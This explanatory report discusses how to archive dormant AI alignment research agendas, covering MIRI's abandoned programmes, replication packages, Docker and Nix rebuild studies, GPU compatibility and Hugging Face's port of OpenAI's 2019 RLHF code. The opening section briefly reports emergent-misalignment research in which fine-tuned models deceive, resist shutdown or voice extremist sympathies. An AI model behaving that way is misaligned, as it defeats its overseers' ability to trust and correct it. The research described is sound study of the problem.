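# Archiving practices that keep dormant alignment agendas cheap to revive

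## What goes missing when an alignment agenda stops

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. It is the core of the wider field of AI safety, which Arb Research define in their third annual review as technical work intended to keep future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. The review lists several dozen lines of work, many of which share neither methods nor assumptions.

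An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own central problem, methods and body of results. Some agendas are mostly experimental. Researchers who study emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tune a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples all show one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and the researchers measure how far the bad behaviour spreads. They have found models that deceive, resist shutdown or voice extremist sympathies, although nobody trained them to. Other agendas are mostly conceptual. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision theory, which a plan for aligning a very capable system might need. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes one of its problems, tiling, as the question of when an agent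 that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe.

An agenda is dormant when nobody is working on it but nobody has shown it to be worthless. Agendas turn over fast enough for this to matter in practice. According to the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), the live agendas had changed completely in five years, and the field had no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or why.

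The best-documented case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that in 2017 began looking for new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train today's systems. Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that none of the staff expected the research to end soon. In *2020 updates and strategy*, he reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the theory. He and many others at the institute still had some hope for the theory.

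It is hard to tell from outside whether such a programme is dormant, so a funder who wants to know has to ask the researchers. Some MIRI staff stayed on to rescue the 2017 work, and MIRI later listed smaller-scale support for it among its activities in 2021 and 2022 in a strategy update. The end of a team doesn't settle the question either. MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, but the members planned to continue as independent researchers, and Arb Research still list the agenda as live. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, a year after launching it with the aim of solving alignment in four years. Commenters on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) disagreed about whether anyone at the company was still pursuing that team's agenda.

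### Why pay for an agenda nobody is using

An insurance funder pays to keep an agenda available in case the favoured approaches fail. The funder can do this without believing in the agenda, as long as they think the favoured approaches might fail together and a different line of work would then be needed quickly.

One reason to fear that current alignment agendas will fail together is that researchers tend to crowd into the same areas. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical essay, compares most of them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. This is one critic's judgement, and no measurement supports it, but a funder who treats preserving other agendas as insurance only has to give it some weight. Optimism also reduces the number of alternatives being pursued. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià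 Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. The same article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the money spent on preservation will turn out to have been unnecessary, as is usual with insurance.

The other reason has to do with time. MIRI's leaders gave up the 2017 programme partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the intellectual range of a person) might arrive. They gave much the same reason in 2024 for their pessimism about agent foundations. Such a judgement can reverse without any change in the research. In the newsletter that announced the team's departure, MIRI also argued for shutting down frontier AI development, which would provide the time the research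 was thought to lack.

The main objection comes from MIRI itself, which wrote in its 2020 update that rescuing the old research takes time away from finding better plans. An archive only partly answers this, because the researchers best placed to build it are about to start something else. An archived agenda may also take too long to restart. If the favoured approaches fail a year before the critical systems arrive, an agenda that needs two years to restart won't be ready in time. Estimates of what it takes to revive a dormant agenda therefore have to include months as well as money, with the months counted from the decision to restart.

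### The parts of an agenda and how each is lost

An agenda consists of code, data, models, results, known dead ends and its researchers' judgement. These disappear in different ways and at different speeds.

Code usually survives as text but stops working, because it depends on dozens of other pieces of software whose maintainers rename functions, change default settings and drop support for old hardware. Data is lost more simply, when a university deletes a former student's storage or someone clears out a folder that a paper links to. Some code is never released. MIRI's 2017 research programme involved software for testing the researchers' intuitions, much of it written in Haskell, and MIRI said at the time that it would not distribute the technical details anytime soon.

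Models matter most to the experimental agendas. A study of emergent misalignment examines particular fine-tuned models, and a later researcher may want to test those models in ways the first team did not think of. If the team fine-tuned them through a company's paid service, the models are stored on that company's machines and become inaccessible when the team closes its account or the company retires the base model. Retraining on the same data gives a similar model, but it may not behave the same way in the respect the researcher wants to study.

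Published results are mostly safe, but somebody still has to maintain them. Between about 2015 and 2017, Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote many articles on alignment for Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, in the site's last years nobody could log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In 2025, the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers use, worked with MIRI to move the public articles there. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the forum's selection from them, says that most had fewer readers than their quality deserved. The rescue worked because the site was still online and people who cared about the articles had the staff to move them.

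Results that were never written down can't be recovered this way. In 2018 Soares mentioned in passing that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was putting little time into papers.

Few researchers write down the approaches they tried and gave up. A failed approach makes a poor paper, and the urgency many in the field feel discourages writing of any kind. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Secrecy adds to the loss. From 2018, MIRI kept most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, partly because it feared that insights about alignment would also help people build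 more powerful systems.

A successor to a failed agenda needs to know why it failed, as the 2017 programme shows. Soares offered three possible causes. If the team executed badly, a better team should try the same thing again. If the domain was hard, the work needs more people or more years. If the theory was flawed, a funder should leave the programme alone. A funder who had only a note that the approach had failed would not know which of these to do.

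The last part, judgement, is lost when researchers leave or move to other topics. When MIRI changed course in 2020, it reported in its update that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Researchers who stay in the field but work on other things forget why they chose one formulation over another, often without noticing, because the choice seemed too obvious to write down at the time.

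### Codified and tacit knowledge

Judgement is harder to archive than the rest because much of it is not in words. Codified knowledge has been written down or stored in a form others can use. For example, a student can learn Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism from a textbook without meeting a physicist. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that practitioners have not written down, and sometimes cannot. MIRI gives the example of research taste, its term for the sense of which problems are worth attacking and which answers would count as progress. The institute used to hire only people whose taste was extremely close to its own. It relaxed this rule somewhat in 2018, once it thought it understood the research area better.

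Someone else can sometimes formalize an intuition that its originator struggled to convey. Soares points out that Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and turned the intuition into equations. Soares saw this as a reason to hold back half-formed ideas until somebody had distilled them. But Maxwell could write his equations only because Faraday's notes existed, which is a reason to archive such notes.

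MIRI's published papers did not by themselves convey the research taste behind them. Soares wrote that he kept meeting people who had read some of the papers, tried to infer why the institute was doing the research, and deeply misunderstood it. He partly blamed the papers, including his own, for poorly explaining what he had been confused about beforehand. This is one researcher's impression of his readers, and nobody tested their understanding. Still, the papers were public and complete, and their authors were available for questions, which is a better position than most dormant agendas will be in.

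### What counts as revival

Reviving a dormant agenda means bringing it to the point where new people can extend its last results. A funder can observe this by looking at what competent newcomers can do, meaning people with general training in the field who have never worked on the agenda. They have revived it when they can reproduce its last main result, explain why the known dead ends failed, and state the next problem to attack. A former member of the team can check their explanation and their choice of next problem in an afternoon's conversation.

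Rerunning the old code meets only the first requirement. Newcomers who run the scripts from an emergent misalignment study and get the published figures still do not know why the original researchers chose that training set, how many others they tried first, or which result surprised them. A conceptual agenda may have no code to run. The equivalent is reconstructing a proof, and a person can follow every step without seeing why anyone wanted the theorem.

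One experiment shows that AI agents can do the engineering for a research project and still produce poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six overall, both clear rejections.

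Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had instructions to seek automated reviews, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. So they had a written account of what was wrong but lacked the judgement to act on it. Newcomers who open an archive full of notes on failed approaches could have the same problem.

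The comparison applies only partly to reviving an agenda. Kirgis and colleagues were measuring whether AI can automate research, and their agents started from a question, with no archive to help them. Human newcomers might have used the criticism better. The study covers two papers, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. There appears to be no controlled study of reviving a dormant alignment agenda, with or without an archive. The closest experience comes from software engineering, particle physics and weapons laboratories, where people have had to revive other kinds of old work.

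A funder can require four archiving measures, each meant to preserve a different part of what would be lost. A replication package contains the code, data, settings and instructions needed to rerun a study, ideally with a pinned environment, which records or stores the exact version of all the software used. Preserved models are saved copies of the systems the researchers studied, including any they modified for the research. Written records cover the open problems, the failed approaches and why each approach failed. Recorded explanations are interviews or talks in which the original researchers explain their choices, in the hope of capturing some of what they would never have written down. The alternative is to fund an active team, typically of one to four researchers, to keep working on the agenda, so that they keep using their judgement and newcomers can learn it from them. The funder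 then has to pay their salaries every year.

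## Replication packages with pinned software environments

A replication package mainly helps newcomers reproduce an agenda's last main result, which is only the first requirement for revival. But it is the easiest of the four archiving measures to test. Software engineers have rebuilt thousands of old programs and counted how many still work.

### What the package holds

A machine-learning study starts with data, trains or examines a model, and produces a few figures and tables. The replication package must include everything used or produced in these steps, plus a way for an outsider to check that they have repeated them correctly.

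Most researchers keep their code in Git, which records every change and gives each saved state, called a commit, its own identifier. The package should name the commit that produced each published figure, because the latest version often no longer produces it. It should also include the full history of changes. Akhlaghi, Infante-Sainz and colleagues say in *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2021) that the history of how a result came about is often as valuable as the result. They put a project's handwritten source at around 100 kilobytes and its full history at a few megabytes, so keeping the history takes little storage.

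The data should be the exact files that the training script read, after any filtering. A link to a public dataset is not enough, because the dataset's owner can change or withdraw it. Each file needs a checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents that lets newcomers check whether their copy is intact. The settings include the learning rate, the number of training steps, the text of every prompt, and any values that someone typed at the command line without saving them. The package also needs the random seeds, which initialize the random number generators that shuffle the data and set the model's initial weights.

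Raw outputs are the model's individual answers or scores before averaging. Newcomers can use them to redraw the figures without running a model, and sometimes to answer questions the first team never asked. They matter most when a study used a company's hosted model to grade answers, as many alignment studies do, because nobody can generate those grades again once the company withdraws the model.

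The package should also list the expected results, with tolerances that show how far a new result can differ before something is probably wrong. It should include a short test run, on perhaps one per cent of the data, that finishes within minutes on an ordinary processor. If the test fails, newcomers know that the software is at fault before they have paid for any computing time.

Akhlaghi and colleagues also require that a project run from start to finish without human help or an internet connection, and that it check its inputs and outputs automatically. Research code seldom does either. They have applied their criteria to several published papers, including work on galaxies, which shows the criteria are practical. But nobody has checked whether packages that meet them last longer than packages that don't.

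### Four ways to fix the environment

A script that trains a model probably calls PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. PyTorch depends on dozens of other packages and on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its graphics processors (GPUs). These in turn depend on the operating system's libraries. A project lasts only as long as its shortest-lived dependency, as Akhlaghi and colleagues put it, so the replication package has to pin the versions of all this software. Of the four common ways to do this, the easiest is also the weakest.

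**A list of versions** is a text file that names each package and its version number. Python's installer can write one with a single command. If the list omits a version number, the installer fetches whatever is current. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* (2026) gives CUDA 13.0 as the standard version, so a list that contains only "torch" now produces a different environment than it did two years ago. More careful projects use a lockfile, which also records the packages that each package depends on. According to *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024), lockfiles fall short when a project draws on more than one software ecosystem. Nearly every machine-learning project does, because it also depends on a compiler and system libraries, which a Python lockfile leaves out.

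**A Dockerfile** covers more. It is a recipe that the program Docker follows to build a container image, a file system snapshot that holds software with almost everything it needs and runs in isolation on another machine. The recipe says which version of Linux to start from, which packages to install and which code to copy in. Docker fetches packages each time it follows the recipe, and it gets whatever the servers offer that day. Bissuel, Orveillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducible container solutions for codes and workflows in materials science* that such recipes give the same result on two machines at the same moment but may give different results on two dates. Even a recipe that looks precise can give different results over time. When Akhlaghi and colleagues were writing, a recipe that began from "Ubuntu 16.04" pointed to files that changed almost every month, and the publisher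 archived only the latest five versions.

**A stored container image** avoids the drift because the team keeps the finished snapshot instead of rebuilding it. Images typically take up a few hundred megabytes to several gigabytes, and those with GPU libraries are near or above the top of that range. An image still relies on the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, and Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that this limits its life to about a decade. It also keeps any security holes in the old software, so newcomers should run it on an isolated machine.

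The bigger drawback for a dormant agenda is that a container image is hard to alter. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) describes upgrading or changing the software inside one as impractical. This doesn't matter to newcomers who only want to rerun the last experiment, but reviving the agenda means extending the work, and for that they also need the recipe for building the image.

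A functional package manager, such as Nix or Guix, gives the strongest guarantee. It treats every package as the output of a function whose inputs are the source code, the build script and all the dependencies, including the compiler, so changing any input produces a different package. Nix names the directory where it stores each package using a hash of all the inputs, which lets several versions coexist. It also builds each package in a sandbox, where the build can use only what the recipe lists. A short text file can therefore fix an entire environment by naming one commit of the package collection. Guix's `time-machine` command recreates an environment from a chosen commit. Newcomers can then change one component and rebuild the rest around it.

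Both programs can also produce a container image, so a team can store the image and the exact recipe together. Getting research software into them is difficult, however. Bissuel and colleagues built a platform for materials scientists on Guix and Apptainer, a container system for shared computing clusters where users lack administrator rights. They could not package some of the programs with Guix, and they list better GPU support among their future work. The GPU problem would affect most experimental alignment agendas from the start.

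### How often old environments still build

In a 2026 study, Malka and colleagues reviewed 60 publications that discuss Docker and reproducibility. They found several claims that sharing a Dockerfile guarantees the same software environment, a belief many scientists hold, but very little evidence for it.

To test this belief, they started with the logs of more than 500,000 automated jobs on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, collected in October 2023. They selected 5,298 jobs that had successfully built a Docker image between July and October of that year and whose conditions they could recreate. Because every build in this sample had once worked, they could avoid a limitation of earlier research, which had also found high failure rates when rebuilding Dockerfiles, 34% in a sample of 560, but hadn't established how many of those files had ever worked.

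Less than two years later, the researchers tried to rebuild each image in a fresh virtual machine with its original settings. Of the 5,298 builds, 3,836 (72%) still worked. Only 43 failed because the base image, the ready-made system that a recipe starts from, was missing.

A successful build can still produce a different environment from the original. To check for this, the researchers needed the original images. They knew where the owners had published 3,620 of them, but could no longer retrieve 2,079 of those. They could compare 1,096 of the surviving images with rebuilt versions, and only 70 pairs had identical package versions. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of packages had changed version.

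Many of those changes were probably harmless. When the researchers ignored the smallest kind of version change, the number of matching pairs rose from 70 to 271. But even when they ignored version numbers, only 573 pairs contained the same packages. In the other 523, nearly half, the rebuilt image had gained or lost packages, which is less likely to be harmless.

The 2,079 missing images are a different kind of failure, because their owners had never promised to keep them and people routinely delete images from public registries. A custodian with a duty to preserve an image should do much better. Still, the number is a good reason for a funder to reject a package that contains only a link to a registry.

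The usual advice for Dockerfiles is to name an exact version of everything. The researchers found that Dockerfiles following this and similar rules were more likely to build, but the rules together explained only about 5% of the variation. One likely reason is that the rules cover the packages a Dockerfile names but not their dependencies. Docker's official library of Dockerfiles, which has a reputation for high quality, did better than the general sample, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building.

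The study covered ordinary open-source projects. It did not single out machine-learning research or test anything on GPUs. Research code that depends on fast-changing libraries may well do worse than 72%. On the other hand, a failed build may still be fixable. Some fixes take ten minutes and others a week, and the researchers did not measure how long repairs would take.

The same three researchers had earlier run a similar test on Nix, with far better results. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports 709,816 builds from 17 dated revisions of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023. Depending on the revision, between 99.68% and 99.95% of packages built, and between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the original. In their 2024 paper, they rebuilt 14,452 of 14,461 packages from one 2017 revision. Three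 of the nine failures happened because the build script rejected the newer operating system or kernel.

The 99.8% rate for Nix and the 72% rate for Docker are not directly comparable. The Nix packages come from a single collection maintained to common standards, while the Docker recipes came from projects of every kind. The researchers also built each Nix package separately and took its source code and dependencies from the project's official cache, a store of finished packages, so the test would have missed a dependency that no longer built or whose source had vanished from the web. The Docker builds had to fetch what they needed from whichever servers still had it.

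The units also differ, since a Nix package is one piece of software and a Docker image is a whole environment that may contain hundreds of them. If an environment needs 200 packages, and each has an independent 99.8% chance of building, the chance that all 200 build is 0.998 to the power of 200, or about 67%. This shows how a tiny failure rate per package can become a large one per environment. It is not a forecast, because real failures are not independent and a Nix user would normally download most of the 200 packages already built.

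The difference in age favours Nix, whose oldest packages were about seven years old when tested, while the Docker builds were less than two. Nix probably preserves environments better because it fixes versions that a typical Dockerfile leaves open, but nobody has measured how much better on the same projects.

The Nix result also depends on the cache, which has long had a policy of never deleting anything. But Malka and colleagues mention discussions about pruning it, and thank the NixOS Foundation for guaranteeing that the revisions they needed would survive. A team that archives its work with Nix should therefore give the custodian a copy of every package the study uses, with the source code.

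### What pinning cannot fix

Even a perfect copy of the software depends on the later machine that runs it. For GPU work, the first such dependency is the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. A container includes the CUDA libraries but uses the driver of the machine it runs on.

NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* states that a newer driver can run software built with an older version of CUDA, without special conditions. Newcomers will nearly always have a newer driver, so drivers are unlikely to be a major problem. The package should still record the oldest driver that will work, which for software built with CUDA 12 is generally version 525, according to NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*.

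A replication package with every version pinned can still fail on newer GPUs. A compiled library such as PyTorch contains machine code for particular GPU generations, and old builds have none for later ones. PyTorch's support table for release 2.12 lists a build for CUDA 12.6 that covers six generations, from Maxwell (2014) to Hopper (2022), but leaves out Blackwell, the next data-centre generation. If a team archived that build, newcomers who rented Blackwell GPUs would find that it had no machine code for their hardware.

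A partial remedy is to include PTX in the build. PTX is an intermediate form of GPU code that the driver translates for newer GPUs. Standard builds don't always contain it, so a team that wants this protection may have to compile PyTorch itself.

Keeping the old hardware only helps for a while. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13.0 cannot compile programs for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs. The last driver branch for those GPUs, 580, is supported until mid-2028. According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), release 2.14 is the last with ready-made CUDA 12 builds, and from 2.15 anyone who wants CUDA 12.6 must compile PyTorch from source. A laboratory with a Volta machine can keep running its archived software, but will find it steadily harder to use anything new alongside it. Studies that used Ampere or Hopper GPUs, as many did from about 2021, do not face this problem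 yet.

Eventually, newcomers will only be able to get GPUs that the archived software doesn't support, and someone will have to port the code.

Proprietary components make this worse because only their owners can maintain them. PyTorch is open source, so in principle anyone can repair it, but it relies on cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed library of neural-network routines. In PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, the developers say they are removing Volta from those builds because newer versions of cuDNN no longer support it, and keeping Volta would have prevented them from updating. The high rebuild rates for Nix come from a collection of open-source software, so they offer no reassurance about proprietary components. Guix's main collection excludes proprietary software, so researchers who need CUDA have to get it from a separate one.

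The same software on the same GPU can give different results from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order they are added in. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies between runs. The differences start at around the seventh significant digit, but training repeats such sums millions of times and can amplify them until the models from two runs answer some questions differently. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. PyTorch has settings that force a consistent order for many operations, which usually makes them slower, but these settings don't guarantee the same numbers on a different GPU or with a later version of PyTorch.

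So newcomers should not expect to match a published figure to the last decimal place. They need a range, and only the original team can supply one cheaply, by training the model several times and recording how much the result varies. If *n* runs gave an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, a new run under the same conditions should fall within

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

about 95% of the time, provided the results are roughly normally distributed. Here *t* is a multiplier from standard statistical tables, and it is larger when there are fewer runs.

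### A worked example

Suppose two researchers are finishing a small study of reward learning, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They trained a reward model on 20,000 human comparisons and found that when people judged two answers equally good, the model gave the longer one a higher score 68% of the time. They repeated the training with five different seeds, and the result had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Each run took two hours on one GPU.

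For five runs *t* is 2.78, so the tolerance is 2.78 × 1.5 × √1.2, or about 4.6 points. Newcomers who get between 63.4% and 72.6% can assume the package works. If they get 58%, they should look for a fault in the software before doubting the finding. Twenty runs with the same spread would have narrowed the tolerance to 3.2 points but taken 30 more GPU hours.

The package contains:

- the Git repository with its full history, and the commit behind each figure
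- the 20,000 comparisons and the test pairs, with checksums
- a settings file for each of the five runs, including its seed
- the model's score for every answer in the test pairs
- a container image of about 8 gigabytes, with its Dockerfile and a complete list of versions
- a note of the GPU model, the driver and the CUDA version
- a script that trains on 200 comparisons without a GPU and checks the result in five minutes
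- a page of instructions, with one command for each figure and the range to expect

A stored image with its Dockerfile is a sensible minimum for a study like this. Nix or Guix would make the environment easier to modify later, but researchers new to either could spend a week getting the GPU libraries to work. Requiring one makes sense only if somebody on the team already uses it.

There appear to be no published measurements of how long such a package takes to prepare. The hours below are estimates for this example and could easily be wrong by half. The first column assumes the researchers prepare the package as the project ends, and the second assumes they prepare it a year later.

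| Task | Hours at the end of the project | Hours a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the code, match commits to figures, write instructions | 6 | 12 |
| Collect the data, check permissions, add checksums | 3 | 8 |
| Recover the settings and seeds for every reported run | 2 | 10 |
| Build and store the environment | 6 | 16 |
| Gather raw outputs and set tolerances | 4 | 12 |
| Write the short test run | 4 | 6 |
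| Have a colleague try the package on a clean machine, and fix what fails | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **74** |

Archiving a project when it ends takes less work than archiving it a year later, mostly because of the software environment. At the end of the project, the environment is still running on the researchers' machine, and they only have to copy it. A year later someone has probably upgraded or wiped that machine, so the researchers must work out from dates and error messages which versions they had. Settings are also easier to record early, while the researchers still remember why one run used a different learning rate and don't have to search old logs for the reason.

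By then, some losses are permanent. If nobody saved the raw outputs, the researchers can retrain the five models in ten hours of GPU time, but the new models will differ slightly from the originals. If a hosted model did the grading and the company has since retired it, they cannot recover the original grades.

The first column could be shorter too. Akhlaghi and colleagues argue that starting a project with good data management is more effective than imposing it just before publication. Researchers who had worked inside a container from the first week, with a script that saved the settings of every run, might finish this package in 15 hours. A funder who wants to save that time has to ask for the package when awarding the grant, because by the final month it is too late to adopt most of the habits that make the work faster.

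## Porting old research code, by hand and with AI agents

Newcomers to a dormant agenda can run its code in the frozen environment, with the original team's software, or port it to current software and hardware. The frozen environment is better for checking a published figure, because nothing has changed that could alter the result. It is also quicker if they can find hardware that the old software supports.

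Extending a dormant agenda usually requires porting its code. New researchers will want to know whether an old finding holds for current models, which developers release for current libraries. The researchers could convert a model to run in the old environment, but they would have to repeat the work for each new model. Few of them will know a library that went out of use before they entered the field.

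Ported code can run without errors and still give different results, because two libraries often do slightly different things under the same name. Newcomers can guard against this by running the old code once in its frozen environment, recording its output and comparing the port's output with that record. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did this in 2023 with a well-known piece of alignment code.

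### OpenAI's 2019 preference-learning code

In 2019 OpenAI published a paper that applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. The method later became central to training chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compared passages written by GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 to write passages that the reward model scored highly. Two of the tasks were stylistic, with GPT-2 continuing a text in a positive tone or with vivid description. The others were summarization.

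OpenAI released the code, which used TensorFlow 1, the first major version of Google's neural network library. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra moved it to PyTorch and explain how in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Hugging Face, 2023). Their 2024 conference version, under the same title, also covers JAX, a newer Google library.

The code, the paper and the human judgements had survived, but some of the text datasets were corrupted or lost. The team replaced them with similar ones and could not say whether this affected the results.

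Finding a machine was harder. The original code split each large batch of examples across eight GPUs and had no way to process it in smaller pieces, so a single GPU ran out of memory. Eight A100s, a newer type, failed because TensorFlow 1 did not work with the CUDA versions that A100s need. Eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each had too little memory. Only eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each worked, and only Amazon rented them, for about $31 an hour. NVIDIA is phasing out the Volta generation, which includes the V100, so this option may not exist for much longer.

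### Details that changed the results

The most damaging difference was in Adam, the algorithm that decides how much to change each of a model's weights during training. Both libraries include it. At step *t*, both versions change a weight by

−*α* × [√(1 − *β*₂ᵗ) / (1 − *β*₁ᵗ)] × *m* / (√*v* + *c*)

Here *α* is the learning rate, *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ control how quickly old values fade from those averages. The small constant *c* prevents division by zero. Users set it through an option called epsilon (*ε*), but the libraries interpret that option differently. TensorFlow uses *c* = *ε*, and PyTorch uses *c* = *ε*√(1 − *β*₂ᵗ). With the usual *β*₂ of 0.999, PyTorch's constant is about 32 times smaller at the first step, and the gap closes as training goes on. A smaller constant makes updates larger, so copying epsilon from TensorFlow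 to PyTorch makes early training more aggressive without producing an error message.

The paper that introduced Adam contains both formulas, so neither version is a mistake. To measure the effect, Hugging Face recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of the original code. The team then gave the same data to the port and compared it with the original after two epochs, or passes through the data.

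| Measure after two epochs | Original code | Port with PyTorch's Adam | Port with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated divergence from the starting model | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of changes large enough to trigger the algorithm's limit | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest increase in the probability of any token | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

In one port from TensorFlow to PyTorch, the model moved about six times as far from its starting point as it should have when trained with PyTorch's own Adam optimizer. Once the team wrote a version of Adam that followed TensorFlow's formula, the port agreed closely with the original. The difference mattered more for larger models. The two versions of Adam performed about equally well on the smallest GPT-2, so a team that checked its port only on a small model could have missed the problem.

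Several smaller details also mattered, or could have:

- The original code divided the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature, which controls how random its writing is, before computing probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the model drifted away from its starting point too quickly and performed worse.
- TensorFlow's variance function divides by the number of values, *n*, while PyTorch's divides by *n* − 1 unless the user changes a setting. For nine example rewards, this gave 0.067 in one library and 0.075 in the other.
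- The original code always generated responses of a fixed length, even after the model had signalled the end of its text. Hugging Face's library could stop at that signal.
- The original code apparently shuffled its data with the same random seed in all eight processes, which the team thought was a bug. Anyone who quietly fixed it while porting would have added another difference to track down.

The 2019 paper mentioned some of the unusual choices, such as a fixed penalty for responses without a full stop in the right place. But the team found that a later OpenAI paper had left a square root out of the formula for the reward model's initial weights, although the code used the correct formula.

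### What the matching curves showed

On the style tasks, the port's learning curves, which plot a model's score during training, were nearly identical to those of the original code. This is stronger evidence that the port is faithful than a matching final score, which two programs can reach even if they train the model differently. The test on recorded data adds to this evidence because it ruled out differences in generated text as a cause of any mismatch.

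However, both sets of curves date from 2023, and both programs used the replacement datasets. The match therefore shows that the port does what the old code does, but not whether the old code, run on the data now available, behaves exactly as it did in 2019.

Hugging Face also did not try to reproduce the summarization work in full, because training was slow and unreliable. One run took almost four days, or nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward went up, but the team struggled to get the behaviour OpenAI had reported, in which the model summarized a text by copying well-chosen sentences. Lost data, unstable training or a missed detail could each explain this.

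Still, the port let the team use OpenAI's old human judgements, collected with one size of GPT-2, to train other models, including Falcon 1B, which did not exist in 2019.

In this case, only the code was out of date. RLHF was one of the most popular topics in AI by 2023, so the team could draw on newer code and on many people who understood the method. Newcomers to a dormant agenda would have less help. Hugging Face did not report how many hours the port took, so this case provides no labour figure for budgeting a revival.

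### What OpenAI could have archived

Copies of the datasets would have helped most, because nobody could recreate the lost text. The next most useful item would have been a recorded batch of prompts and responses, with their rewards and the measurements after the first few updates. Hugging Face had to rent the last suitable machine to produce such a batch. A thousand examples of the length OpenAI used come to 88,000 tokens, or less than a megabyte.

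OpenAI could also have saved its learning curves as numbers, with several seeds for every task. Hugging Face could then have checked whether its summarization run was within the normal range. An option to process each batch in pieces would have let the code run on a single GPU, though slowly, without changing the method.

A recorded batch can reveal differences in library conventions even if nobody foresaw them. A list of conventions would leave out any that the team hadn't noticed. The 2019 team, for example, had little reason to think that the meaning of epsilon would cause trouble.

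### AI agents and published code

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. Agents can now do much of the work that took up Hugging Face's time.

AI agents are best at rerunning code that is known to work. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests them on published papers whose code the benchmark's creators had already run successfully. At the hardest level, an agent gets the code and data but no Dockerfile or instructions, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agent in 2024 scored 19%, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used 45 of these papers, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36%. Princeton's results page for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's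 coding agent, lists 78% for Claude Opus 4.5, at a cost of $87, or about $2 a paper. The maintainers corrected grading errors by hand and then declared the benchmark solved, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, removed faulty tasks and shortcuts from the benchmark, and the best agent still solved all 39 tasks in the new version. They also ran a small randomized trial in which five coauthors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. They finished about twice as fast with an agent, and a fifth of the attempts without one hit the three-hour limit. The trial did not measure whether the final answers were correct.

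Old archives are usually messier. Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents on replication materials from 54 social science papers, without fixing missing dependencies or file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude Code overcame these problems every time and fully reproduced 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex fully reproduced 36%. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that the results were reproducible, except for a few tasks they had chosen because they were impossible.

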